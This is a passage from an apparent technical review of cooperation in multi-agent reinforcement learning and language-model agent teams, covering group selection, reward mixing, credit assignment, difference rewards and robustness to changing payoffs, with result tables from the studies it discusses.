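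With the genetic algorithm, clones scored on the mean or the minimum collected the most food. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, but clones scored on the minimum divided the food almost equally. Random groups divided it less equally. With Q-learning, central control outperformed separate policies under all three scores, and the minimum again produced the most even division. The minimum also did best in a second task, in which agents cross an intersection.

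These results support using the minimum to equalise outcomes, but they are weak evidence that group selection overcomes selfishness. Schossau and colleagues say that their equitable agents did better than purely selfish ones, yet no condition rewarded an agent for its own food alone. Even the mean, the condition closest to ordinary practice, is a fully collective reward. The foraging task also requires no explicit cooperation, so it may not have been a social dilemma.

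The comparison between clones and random groups also does not measure selection within groups. All four members of a random group received the same score, so a free-rider could not outscore its partners. The clones' advantage may come from clearer feedback, because a clone's score depends only on its own genome, while the score in a random group also depends on three other genomes. Central control likewise replaces four learners with one decision-maker, which removes both conflicts of interest and the difficulty of coordinating.

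Relatedness matters when agents have individual scores. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated robots without memory evolved high rates of helping when each was paired with its own clone. In all ten simulations, robots with random partners evolved to help less often than expected by chance.

### Teams of language models

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) studied competition between groups without training the models. They ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament between two teams of three agents, all based on the same language model, five times per condition for each of three models. No team was copied or eliminated, so the tournament tests how models respond to a description of team competition, but not what selection between teams would produce.

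The prompt used neutral names for the two actions. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner 0. Agents saw the history of their matches, revised a plan every five rounds and could leave a match early. The conditions differed in who played whom, but also in the stated goal:

- In "repeated interactions", there were no teams, all six agents played each other, and each aimed for the highest personal score.
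- In "group competition", agents played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest team score.
- In the combined condition, agents played both teammates and rivals, and aimed for the highest team and personal scores.

The table shows how often the agents cooperated over all rounds. The figures in brackets are for the first round of a match, when the prompt hid the opponent's identity and team.

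| Model | Repeated interactions | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14b | 0.22 (0.27) | 0.23 (0.26) | 0.32 (0.39) |
| Phi4 reasoning | 0.21 (0.29) | 0.13 (0.29) | 0.43 (0.43) |
| Cogito 14b | 0.50 (0.61) | 0.59 (0.71) | 0.55 (0.65) |

Two of the three models cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated more with teammates. Cogito cooperated most under group competition alone. Tonini and Galke suspect that it didn't understand the game well, since it gave the least accurate answers to questions about the game.

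The team goal could explain the increase even if rivalry had no effect. When two teammates play, cooperating adds 1 point to their joint score if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, so an agent that cares only about its team's total should always cooperate with a teammate. The mixing formula for two agents gives this game a self-interest level of 0.6, which means an agent should cooperate once it values a teammate's points at more than two thirds of its own. The combined prompt included both goals but no weights for them, so F is undefined but probably well above zero.

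Tonini and Galke's three conditions can't isolate the effect of rivalry because none of them has a team with the same shared goal and no rival team. The first-round results have a similar problem. In the combined condition, two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with a stranger could benefit its own team. In the group competition condition, every opponent was a rival. The first-round estimates are also uncertain, and for both Qwen3 and Phi4 the confidence interval in the combined condition overlaps with those in the other two.

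### Does group selection reward hostility to outsiders?

A group can get ahead of its rivals by doing better or by making them do worse. If training copies the groups that beat others, it may reward agents for harming outsiders as well as for helping each other. Multilevel selection models omit this possibility if each group's success depends only on its own members.

A short calculation shows when harm would pay. Suppose that copying depends on a group's payoff relative to the average of all m groups, as in Cooney and colleagues' model. A group spends e to reduce one rival's payoff by h. Its own payoff falls by e, but the average falls by (e + h)/m, so the attack improves its relative position if

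$$h > (m-1)\,e$$

With two groups, an attack is worthwhile whenever the rival loses more than the attacker does. With twenty, the rival has to lose more than nineteen times as much. Having many groups therefore weakens the incentive to attack, but attacks that do a lot of damage at little loss to the attacker can still be worthwhile. The fine in Wang and colleagues' games takes 1 from the agent that imposes it and 50 from its target, so if agents could use it on rival groups, it would be worthwhile with as many as 50 groups.

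Some evolutionary theorists think that human altruism and hostility to outsiders developed together in this way. *Sustainability, behavior patterns and crises* (2025) summarises this hypothesis, known as parochial altruism, which holds that neither trait would have been viable alone but that together they helped groups win conflicts. In the simulation in *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (Volkmer and Alsabah, 2022), a bias against outsiders made groups more cohesive and more aggressive, although the programmers had built the bias in.

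In *Super-additive cooperation*, which inspired the language-model tournament, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated individuals whose treatment of insiders and outsiders could evolve. Individuals could transfer resources to a partner, and each transfer doubled in value. When groups competed and members of the same group also interacted repeatedly, individuals often evolved to start generously with insiders and increase their transfers over time. With outsiders, they started low and tended to give back less than they received. The researchers found the same pattern in an experiment with two groups in Papua New Guinea, where the odds of a larger first transfer were about six times as high for an insider as for an outsider.

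Transferring little to outsiders is ungenerous, but it isn't an attack, and the game offered no way to destroy an outsider's resources. Efferson and colleagues also note that dealings with outsiders had little effect on fitness in the combined scenario, so part of the pattern reflects weak selection. Their results support the prediction that cooperation will stop at the group's boundary, but they can't show whether selection would favour giving up resources to harm outsiders.

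In the group competition condition of the language-model tournament, models played only against rivals, so the rates of 0.23, 0.13 and 0.59 measure cooperation with rivals. Compared with play without teams, Phi4 cooperated less, Qwen3 about the same and Cogito more. In the combined condition, all three cooperated more with teammates than with rivals, and the gap was largest for Phi4. If Phi4 had cooperated with rivals there as often as it did under group competition, and all matches had been equally long, it would have cooperated with teammates about 88 per cent of the time.

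In any single round, an agent that values only its own team's points does best by defecting against a rival. The tournament results are therefore consistent with both a wish to harm the other team and indifference to its score. They also show that agents can cooperate at a high overall rate while treating teammates and rivals very differently, so experimenters need to report the cooperation rate for each group separately.

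Training can use group selection without giving groups a chance to harm each other. In Wang and colleagues' system, all five agents in an episode belong to the same group, and reward networks compete only through their scores. A designer can also score two teams together. Kumar, Saito and colleagues did this in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), where they evolved written rules for two teams of language-model agents. They arrived at a rule against aggression "unless attacked", but their score also penalised conflict directly.

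Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, note that conflict between groups increases cooperation within them but lowers overall efficiency. In their experiments, simply letting people compare their group with another raised both cooperation and efficiency. Keeping groups of agents apart in training removes the incentive for hostility, but it does not teach cooperation between groups, and the agents may have no consistent way of treating a rival they meet later.

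### The search for a threshold

None of these studies of learning agents tested whether cooperation appears once between-group selection strength λ passes the threshold λ*. Wang and colleagues compared designs but did not vary the strength of selection, Schossau and colleagues changed the score and the make-up of the groups, and Tonini and Galke had no selection. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* found experimentally that competition between groups sharply increased people's contributions to a public good, but it tested only one strength of that competition, equal to the strength of competition within groups.

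The closest test with neural networks varied relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated 200 groups of eight foraging robots, each controlled by a network with 33 evolving connection weights. A robot that brought in food could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven split a reward of b equally. They set relatedness r to about 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 by varying the number of clones in each group. They combined these values with five cost-benefit ratios and ran 20 populations for 500 generations under each combination.

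Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare when it was smaller, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, but individual populations came to differ widely. The rule therefore held for networks in which many mutations had large effects and genes interacted, although its usual derivation assumes that mutations have small effects and genes act independently. But every robot reproduced according to its own fitness, so the experiment found a threshold in relatedness, not in λ.

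Efferson and colleagues varied the strength of competition between groups in simulations of evolving strategies without learning. When two groups competed, the one with more resources was more likely to win, and a parameter set how strongly the difference in resources affected the odds. Competition alone sustained cooperation within groups only at the highest setting. Even then, migration had to be low, with 8 of 24 members moving per generation rather than 16, and members had to move before they played, so that the gains from cooperation stayed in the group for the contest. Adding repeated interactions within groups allowed cooperation to survive at much lower settings, although repeated interactions alone also failed to sustain it. The multilevel models predict the same pattern when group competition is combined with reward sharing instead of reciprocity.

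Efferson and colleagues found less support for the prediction that cooperation depends on highly cooperative starting groups. Their results were nearly identical whether everyone started out selfish or as a reciprocator. Mutation in their simulations keeps producing new strategies, so cooperative groups can arise even if none exist at the start.

Varying the strength of selection in Wang and colleagues' system might not reveal a threshold. The formula for λ* depends on what an individual gains by defecting inside a cooperative group. When agents in a group share a reward network, those with a selfish network can't exploit those with a generous one in the same episode, so even weak selection on group returns might eventually favour generous networks. A better test would mix different reward networks within each group, then vary how strongly the group's return affects copying relative to the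 individual's.

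## Why can a fully collective reward make agents perform worse?

A fully collective reward gives agents the right incentives, since no agent can gain at the group's expense. Yet in Willis and colleagues' check on their estimates, groups collected the most when each agent kept some extra weight on its own reward. Agents still have to learn from experience which of their actions raise the collective reward. This requires credit assignment, which means working out which agent's action, and at which moment, caused a reward. Credit assignment gets harder when every agent's results are combined into one number.

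### How sharing hides an action's effect

Suppose that seven agents' rewards vary randomly from episode to episode, independently and with the same variance σ². One agent tries an action that raises its own reward by Δ and changes nobody else's. Under the mixing formula, its mixed reward rises by sΔ, while the variance of that mixed reward is

$$\sigma^2\left[s^2+\frac{(1-s)^2}{n-1}\right]$$

The number of samples needed to detect an effect is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. Dividing by s²Δ² and substituting the other-regarding weight F gives

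$$N \;\propto\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\big[1+(n-1)F^2\big]$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a selfish agent and 7 when seven agents share a collective reward, so an agent on the collective reward needs seven times as many samples as a selfish agent to notice that the action works. At s = 0.25, where F is 1/2, it needs 2.5 times as many.

For an action that helps others, sharing has a second effect. If the action costs the agent c and gives the others B in total, the mixed reward changes by s(FB − c), and the number of samples is proportional to

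$$\frac{1+(n-1)F^2}{(FB-c)^2}$$

Sharing more of the reward adds noise to each agent's reward but also makes the benefit to others a larger part of it. The table compares an action that gives the agent a reward of 1 with one that gives the others a total of 2 without reducing the agent's own reward. Sample counts are multiples of the number a selfish agent needs for the first action.

| F | Action that benefits the agent | Action that benefits the others | Sum |
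|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Undetectable | – |
| 1/4 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 3/4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

An agent that has to learn both actions does so fastest at an intermediate mix, here around F = 0.45. The best mix depends on the game. If helping lowers the agent's own reward by 0.5, the sums are 12.5 at F = 1/2, 8.8 at 3/4 and 10.1 at 1, so more sharing is worthwhile. The agent can't detect the effect of helping at F = c/B, the threshold above which helping increases its reward. Just above this threshold, the incentive to help is very weak, so agents may take a long time to cooperate.

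The factor of seven holds only if the noise in the agents' rewards is independent. If all the rewards rose and fell together, the collective reward would require 49 times as many samples, although a critic that predicts the common part can remove much of this noise. If the agents compete for a fixed number of apples, any extra apples one agent gets by luck are lost to the others, so the group's total may vary very little.

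*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) shows the same trade-off in two foraging tasks. Agents trained on the global reward converged in both. Agents trained on their own rewards can learn faster, especially in large groups, but may settle on a poor joint policy when the task requires cooperation.

### Lazy agents

A lazy agent learns to do little because it is rewarded for its teammates' work. If six teammates are gathering apples, the seventh gets nearly the same reward whether it works or stands still. Working may even seem harmful, since an unskilled agent can get in the others' way and lower the reward all seven receive.

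A lazy agent under a collective reward hasn't learned that holding back lowers its own reward whenever its work would have raised the group's total. This differs from free-riding in a social dilemma such as a public goods game, where a selfish agent gains by holding back. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem both in classical multi-agent learning and in teams of language models.

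An idle agent isn't necessarily lazy, though. Willis and colleagues' seven apple-pickers, for instance, would have done better as a group if six of them had been idle. To find out whether an agent is lazy, an experimenter has to replace it with a more active one and see whether the group's total rises.

A collective reward does not always produce lazy agents. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites studies of the video game StarCraft in which agents with shared network parameters, trained by PPO on the team reward alone, did as well as agents trained with methods designed for credit assignment. Sharing parameters may help because one network learns from every agent's experience, which gives it several times as many samples per episode.

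### Giving each agent its own credit

Yliniemi and Tumer note that the other agents in an environment obscure what any one of them contributes. A difference reward tries to isolate that contribution by subtracting what the group would have achieved without the agent's action:

$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\varnothing, a_{-i})$$

G is the group's total reward, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, and ∅ is a default action such as doing nothing. Only the first term depends on what agent i does, so an action that raises $D_i$ raises G by the same amount. Rewards the agent can't affect appear in both terms and cancel, along with their noise.

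In the public goods game with seven agents and a multiplier of 3, contributing one unit lowers the contributor's own reward by 0.57 and raises the group's average by 0.29. The group's total rises by 2, so the difference reward for contributing is 2, whatever the others do.

The second term is hard to calculate because it describes something that didn't happen. A designer has to rerun the simulation without the action or train a model to estimate the result. In Clean Up, the benefit of cleaning may arrive many steps later, so the rerun has to be long. A difference reward can also miss the value of starting a joint task. Willis and colleagues found that at least two agents must clean the river at once to reduce pollution, so an agent that cleans alone earns no credit. Thakar extends difference rewards to teams with several conflicting objectives.

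Value decomposition learns the division of credit instead. In value decomposition networks (VDN), each agent has its own estimate $Q_i$ of how good an action is, and training adjusts the estimates until their sum predicts the team's return:

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

Each agent can then choose the action with the highest $Q_i$ on its own, and together these choices maximise the sum. But a sum can't represent cases where cleaning is worthwhile only if another agent cleans too. Guo and colleagues found that VDN outperformed selfish training in several games, including all three versions of the apple harvest. In Clean Up, however, VDN scored only 14 on their count of cleaned river tiles, compared with 9 for selfish agents and 110 for agents trained by PPO on the collective reward.

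Le and Ta take a third approach, which keeps the individual rewards separate. When their method updates an agent's policy, it counts another agent's rewards only from the first moment the agent's action could have affected them. If two robots work in separate rooms for 50 steps, neither robot's rewards from those steps add noise to the other's learning. When no agent ever affects another, the upper bound on the samples their method needs is n times smaller than the bound for the standard method, which matches the factor of seven above.

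### Nine games, five mixes

Guo and colleagues tested how much collective reward is best by training agents at five values of F in each of nine games. Clean Up and Mushrooms resemble the games that Willis and colleagues used. The others work as follows:

- In Coins, two agents pick up coins of two colours. Every coin is worth 1 to the agent that takes it, but taking one of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2.
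- Harvest is the apple game in three layouts. Open has no internal walls. Closed puts the apples in two rooms with one entrance each, which an agent can guard. Partnership gives each room two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.
- In Coop Mining, an agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Gold pays 8 to each miner, but two to four agents have to mine it within three steps of one another.
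- In Gift Refinement, a token is worth 1 to its holder. Giving it away turns it into three tokens, and this works twice, so one token can become nine.
- In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" resources, then meet in pairs. Their payoffs depend on the proportions that each has collected.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return. The last column gives Guo and colleagues' estimate of the sharing required, which is the smallest F whose return is at least 95 per cent of the best.

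| Game | F = 0 | F = 1/4 | F = 1/2 | F = 3/4 | F = 1 | F required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 | 1/2 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 | 1 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 | 3/4 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 | 3/4 |
| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 | 1/2 |
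| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 | 1/4 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 | 1/2 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 | 1/2 |

Some sharing improved the return in every game. The fully collective reward had the highest mean return in five games, and an intermediate mix had the highest in the other four. The intermediate mix led by a large margin only in Clean Up, where agents collected 1,780 at F = 1/2, compared with 970 under the fully collective reward. Even F = 1/4 did better than full sharing in that game. In the other three of these four games, the best mix was ahead by 2 to 15 per cent.

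Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes credit assignment easier in Clean Up. Their behaviour counts partly support this. Agents trained on the best mix scored 107 for cleaned tiles and agents on the collective reward scored 110, so both groups learned to clean. The collective reward's lower returns probably come from problems with picking apples, or from cleaning at the wrong times. Picking an apple mainly benefits the picker, and the noise calculation predicts that such actions are the hardest to learn from a collective reward. The counts are only a rough guide, though, because in Coop Mining agents on the best mix mined less than half as much gold as agents on the collective reward but had slightly higher returns.

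Gift Refinement shows the opposite pattern. Guo and colleagues infer from its steep losses under partial sharing that the temptation to free-ride is especially strong. But when an agent gives away a token, it loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, so giving should already be worthwhile for the giver at any F above 1/3. Noise could also explain the losses. With five agents, the formula for helpful actions implies that learning to give takes 8 units of samples at F = 1/2, 2.1 at 3/4 and 1.25 at 1. Giving would therefore be about six times easier to learn under the collective reward than at F = 1/2, even though the incentive favors it in both cases.

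Agents can also become too restrained. In Harvest, Guo and colleagues tried Social Value Orientation with its most altruistic target, which penalises an agent for doing well relative to the others. These agents sometimes left apples for others to pick, so more apples stayed on the map and the group harvested fewer. A high score for restraint therefore doesn't guarantee a high return. The collective reward doesn't have this fault, because it counts an apple equally whoever eats it.

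### Why the estimates disagree

The two studies agree fairly well on Clean Up. Willis and colleagues estimated that the necessary F is between 2/5 and 1/2, and Guo and colleagues found 1/2. For the apple harvest, Willis and colleagues estimated a value between 1/3 and 2/5, far below the 3/4 or 1 in the table.

Part of the gap comes from the criterion. In open Harvest, F = 3/4 reached 393 out of 420, or 93.6 per cent, just below the 95 per cent cut-off. Willis and colleagues instead accept any mix that isn't significantly worse than the best. If each figure is an average of five runs, as in their study, 393 would probably pass that test, and the requirement would fall to 3/4. But F = 1/2 reached only 283, too low to pass either test.

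The rest must come from the games or the training. Guo and colleagues redesigned the maps, and their three layouts show that walls matter. At F = 1/4, agents collected 191 in the closed version but 70 in the open version, barely more than selfish agents. Unlike Willis and colleagues, Guo and colleagues don't describe introducing companions and sharing gradually, so their agents had to learn the game and how to share it at the same time. Parameter sharing, which only Guo and colleagues used, is a less likely cause, because their shared and separate networks had almost identical learning curves.

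The disagreement over Mushrooms is sharper. Sharing lowered the return slightly in Willis and colleagues' version, but F = 1/2 raised it from 232 to 415 in Guo and colleagues' version. The rules differ, since orange mushrooms destroy red ones in the first version and take 0.2 from every agent in the second, but training could explain much of the difference in results. Without a gradual build-up, Guo and colleagues' selfish agents may have failed to learn which mushrooms lead to reward later, as Willis and colleagues' agents did.

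Sharing rewards could then have helped by making the better choice easier to see. A blue mushroom brings 3 to the other four agents and nothing to the eater, while a red one brings the eater 1. If only these immediate rewards are counted, blue becomes the better choice once F exceeds 1/3. Above that level, an agent can learn to prefer blue without learning that eating certain mushrooms makes more of them grow.

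### When nobody sees the helpful act

In some games, agents fail to cooperate even though they lose nothing by cooperating. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026) introduces one with two agents, two locked doors and a single key on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 once both doors are open. The first agent to open its door therefore has to drop the key so the other can use it. Each agent sees only the nine cells around it, so an agent that finds the key can't tell whether the other left it there. Malenfant and Richards call help that the recipient can't detect a hidden gift.

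Agents trained with nine learning algorithms, including PPO, VDN and COMA, all ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. This included COMA even though it compares an agent's action with its alternatives, much as a difference reward does. With several of the algorithms, agents learned never to drop the key. An agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, so temptation doesn't explain the failure.

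Showing each agent its own last action helped, but telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not. Agents trained by a plain policy-gradient method with this record of their last action opened both doors far more often than random agents, although results varied widely between runs. PPO, COMA and the other value-based method in this test still failed. The recipient can't see the gift, but the agents improved when the giver had a record of its own act. The order of events also mattered, since agents given their last eight actions in scrambled order almost never succeeded.

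Malenfant and Richards also tested the individual and collective rewards separately. Agents never opened both doors with only the individual reward, and with only the collective reward they sometimes did, but much less often than with the two rewards combined. The individual reward helps because an agent has to learn to find the key and open its door before dropping the key can achieve anything.

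Directly rewarding an agent for dropping the key after opening its door made learning faster. Penalising it for keeping the key backfired, because agents seemed to avoid the key altogether. Malenfant and Richards had more success with a correction to the learning rule that makes each update account for how the collective reward depends on a changing policy. The correction made cooperation more reliable without altering the rewards, but the designer must know which part of the reward is individual and which is collective.

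### Balancing the two rewards or separating them

Earlier studies also found that individual rewards can help a team learn, but they meant something different by "individual reward". Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a preferred way of doing a shared task. Each agent's training reward was α times the team's reward plus (1 − α) times a reward for following its preference. If abandoning the best team action gains an agent 1 in preference reward and loses the team 3, the agent still earns more from the team action as long as α is above 1/4. A preference can therefore influence training without changing which joint action is best.

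In one experiment, four predators had to surround a prey on a ten-by-ten grid. The best mix had values of α between 0.09 and 0.35, so most of the weight was on the preferences. Predators trained with this mix caught the prey in about 18 steps, which Durugkar and colleagues describe as more than twice as good as their strongest baseline. In a second task, four agents played notes that had to form valid chords, and the best mix scored over three times as much as the team reward alone.

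These results don't show that selfishness helps a team, because the preferences weren't the agents' own payoffs. Three of the four preferred ways of hunting were policies that could already catch the prey, so a preference for one of them works partly as a hint. Hints can't be the whole explanation, because even agents that preferred random moves did better with an intermediate mix than with the team reward alone.

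Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue against adding individual and team rewards. In football, a team gets a reward only when it scores, so designers often add smaller rewards for good passes and shots. Agents may then pursue passes and shots instead of goals. Their method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies. One learns from the individual reward and plays the game during training, while the other learns from the team reward using the same experience. A penalty on the difference between the policies first draws the team policy towards the individual one, then gradually reverses. After training, agents use only the team policy.

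In a five-against-five football simulation, IRAT reached an average of six goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods took at least 20 million. Agents trained only on the team reward learned slowly but were optimizing the right goal, and they caught up near the end of the 50 million steps. Agents trained on the sum of the individual and team rewards improved quickly at first but never caught up, because they were optimizing a slightly wrong goal.

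### Telling a learning failure from an incentive problem

Low cooperation can mean that agents have learned that defecting pays, or that they haven't learned that cooperating does. Raising F and watching the result can't separate the two, because it changes both the incentive and how easily agents can detect it. Three other tests keep the reward mix fixed:

| Test | If incentives are the cause | If learning is the cause |
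|---|---|---|
| Replace one agent's policy with a cooperative one | Its mixed reward falls | Its mixed reward rises |
| Start the whole group with cooperative policies and continue training | Cooperation declines | Cooperation tends to last |
| Use many more samples for each update | Little improvement | Cooperation tends to rise |

The first two tests may give different results. In a stag hunt, a lone cooperator does worse than it would by defecting, but a group that starts out cooperating has no reason to stop. The agents then need to start out more cooperative, or share enough reward that cooperating is the better choice even among defectors. The second test also has to run long enough to rule out the possibility that agents are slowly unlearning cooperation.

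If incentives cause the poor performance, the designer has to increase sharing or change the payoffs, and a better learning algorithm will not be enough. If the cause is a learning problem, more sharing may make performance worse, as it did in Clean Up above F = 1/2. Options in that case include difference rewards, a gradual curriculum, a record of the agent's own actions, and more data.

Selfish agents may have scored zero in Clean Up because they had a reason to leave the cleaning to others, or because they couldn't learn that cleaning helps when the river was too dirty for any apples to grow. Willis and colleagues avoided the second problem by first training an agent with pollution capped, so that any cleaning produced some apples. Their selfish agents later cleaned the river whenever the apples ran out. The maps and rules differ between the two studies, but this suggests that part of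 the failure at F = 0 was a failure to learn, which a designer could reduce without sharing rewards.

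## Does cooperation last when the reward mix or the payoffs change?

In the public goods game with five agents and a multiplier of 3, agents that keep half of their own reward (s = 0.5) gain 0.1 in mixed reward for each unit they contribute. Suppose they have learned to contribute, and the designer then changes the mix while they are still learning. Raising s to 0.55 should not change their behavior, because contributing still increases their mixed reward. Raising it to 0.7 should gradually lead them to defect, because each contributed unit now lowers that reward by 0.1. Cutting the multiplier to 2 and leaving s at 0.5 has the same effect.

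### How fast cooperation would decline

How quickly cooperation declines depends heavily on how settled the agents' policies are. The table shows how long it takes, under the softmax-gradient equation, for agents that choose between contributing everything and nothing to contribute only half the time.

| Contribution rate before the change | s raised to 0.7 | s raised to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66 | 17 |
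| 99% | 541 | 135 |
| 99.9% | 5,064 | 1,266 |

Removing sharing makes the incentive to defect four times as strong as it is at s = 0.7, so cooperation declines four times as fast. But agents that start at 99 per cent cooperation take about eight times as long to decline as agents that start at 90 per cent. An experimenter who stops after 500 time units could therefore conclude that one group is robust and the other is not, even though both have the same incentives.

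Exploration speeds up the decline because it keeps agents from settling as firmly on cooperation. It also weakens the prediction that changes within the margin don't reduce cooperation. With Boltzmann Q-learning at a temperature of 0.01, agents contribute over 99 per cent of the time at both s = 0.5 and s = 0.55. At a temperature of 0.05, they contribute 88 per cent of the time at s = 0.5, 73 per cent at s = 0.55 and 12 per cent at s = 0.7.

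### Payoffs that grow, shrink and swing

The experiments in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (January 2026) varied the size of the payoffs during training. The agents didn't have a fixed reward mix. They used peer incentives, which means that they rewarded or penalised each other as they played. Training lasted 4,000 epochs of ten episodes, with 20 runs per method, and the payoffs followed one of four schedules:

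- They grew steadily to five times their original size.
- They decayed exponentially to about 2 per cent of their original size.
- They started at ten times their original size and rose by one more multiple every 1,000 epochs.
- They swung between large and almost zero, with each swing smaller than the last.

The games were a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coins with two or four agents, and an apple harvest with twelve. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner −3.

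Most of the existing methods failed when the payoffs changed. In one of them, MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, set to 1 in these experiments. A token of 1 is exactly enough to make cooperation worthwhile in this prisoner's dilemma. When the payoffs grow steadily, the token is too small after the first epoch and would need to be worth 5 by the end. Cooperation under MATE declined in every combination of game and schedule except the apple harvest with steady growth, and in some cases it fell below the level of agents with no incentives.

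MATE also failed when payoffs decayed. A token that was too small can't explain this failure, because the token needed shrinks with the payoffs. The token may instead have become too large relative to the payoffs. By the last epoch, it was worth over fifty times the difference between cooperating and defecting, so even small errors in when agents sent tokens would have mattered more than the payoffs.

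LIO, in which agents learn how much to reward each other, held up under all four schedules in four-agent Coins but got worse in the other games. Inequity aversion, which penalises unequal results using fixed coefficients, never did better than plain selfish learning in either version of Coins.

The proposed method, DRIVE, replaces fixed incentives with differences between the agents' own rewards. Suppose one player defects and gets 0 while its partner cooperates and gets −3:

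1. The defector has done at least as well as it expected, so it reports its reward of 0 to its partner.
2. The partner subtracts this figure from its own average reward and sends back the result, −3 if it has been exploited throughout.
3. The defector adds −3 to its reward, and the partner subtracts −3 from its own.

The defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0, so defecting no longer pays. If all payoffs double, the difference doubles and the exchange still works. In the experiments, the first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE's learning curves. The fourth caused brief dips when payoffs were close to zero and neither action had much to gain, but cooperation soon recovered. MATE did not recover from its dips. The results are mostly learning curves, with few exact cooperation rates.

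DRIVE depends on honest reports. The researchers argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by withholding them, but their two-player payoff table shows that a defector who sends no report keeps the full reward for defecting. The method is therefore better suited to systems where one designer can build the exchange into every agent than to systems where agents have separate owners.

A fixed reward mix should also sustain cooperation when the payoffs are rescaled, without any exchange of messages. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2, so agents need an other-regarding weight F above 1/2 to cooperate, whatever the scale. All the learners also normalised their returns in each epoch, which cancels a change of scale. Normalisation would do the same for a mixed reward, because it scales with its parts. The experiments didn't include a reward mix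 for comparison.

None of the schedules made defection more attractive relative to cooperation. If only the lone defector's payoff rose, from 0 to 0.5, the F needed for cooperation would rise from 1/2 to 3/4, and agents with a weight of 0.6 would no longer have a reason to cooperate. DRIVE should still work then, because swapping the two unequal payoffs favours cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, but nobody tested it. The schedules also began with the first epoch of training, so they test whether agents can learn to cooperate while payoffs drift. They don't test whether a group that has long cooperated would continue to do so.

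### Harsher payoffs and more exploration

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, varied how attractive defection was. They placed 900 agents on a 30-by-30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1 and mutual defection gave 0, while a lone defector got 1 + D and its partner got −D. They varied the harshness D from 0.10 to 0.40. All agents shared one Q-learning network, whose only inputs were the last moves of the agent and its neighbours.

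The agents chose actions by softmax, with a temperature that fell during training. Weng and Lee measured exploration by the average temperature over the first half of this cooling period. After 95,000 training steps they switched learning off, set the temperature to 0.1 for every population, and recorded cooperation for 5,000 steps. They ran each combination of exploration and harshness with 30 random seeds.

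Average cooperation fell gradually as either exploration or harshness increased. Weng and Lee found the greatest harshness at which agents still cooperated more than 55 per cent of the time. This limit dropped steadily as exploration increased. Populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents showed much the same decline with exploration.

Cooperation stayed high at low exploration, even with harsh payoffs, although the agents were entirely selfish (F = 0) and should have defected everywhere according to the self-interest threshold. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by D and raises its partner's by 1 + D, so in a single round it serves the agent only if F exceeds D/(1 + D), which ranges from 0.09 to 0.29 across the grid. The agents probably cooperated because they met the same neighbours at every step and could see their last moves, so cooperating could increase an agent's later rewards by keeping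 a neighbour cooperative. The boundary that Weng and Lee found marks where this kind of cooperation fails to form.

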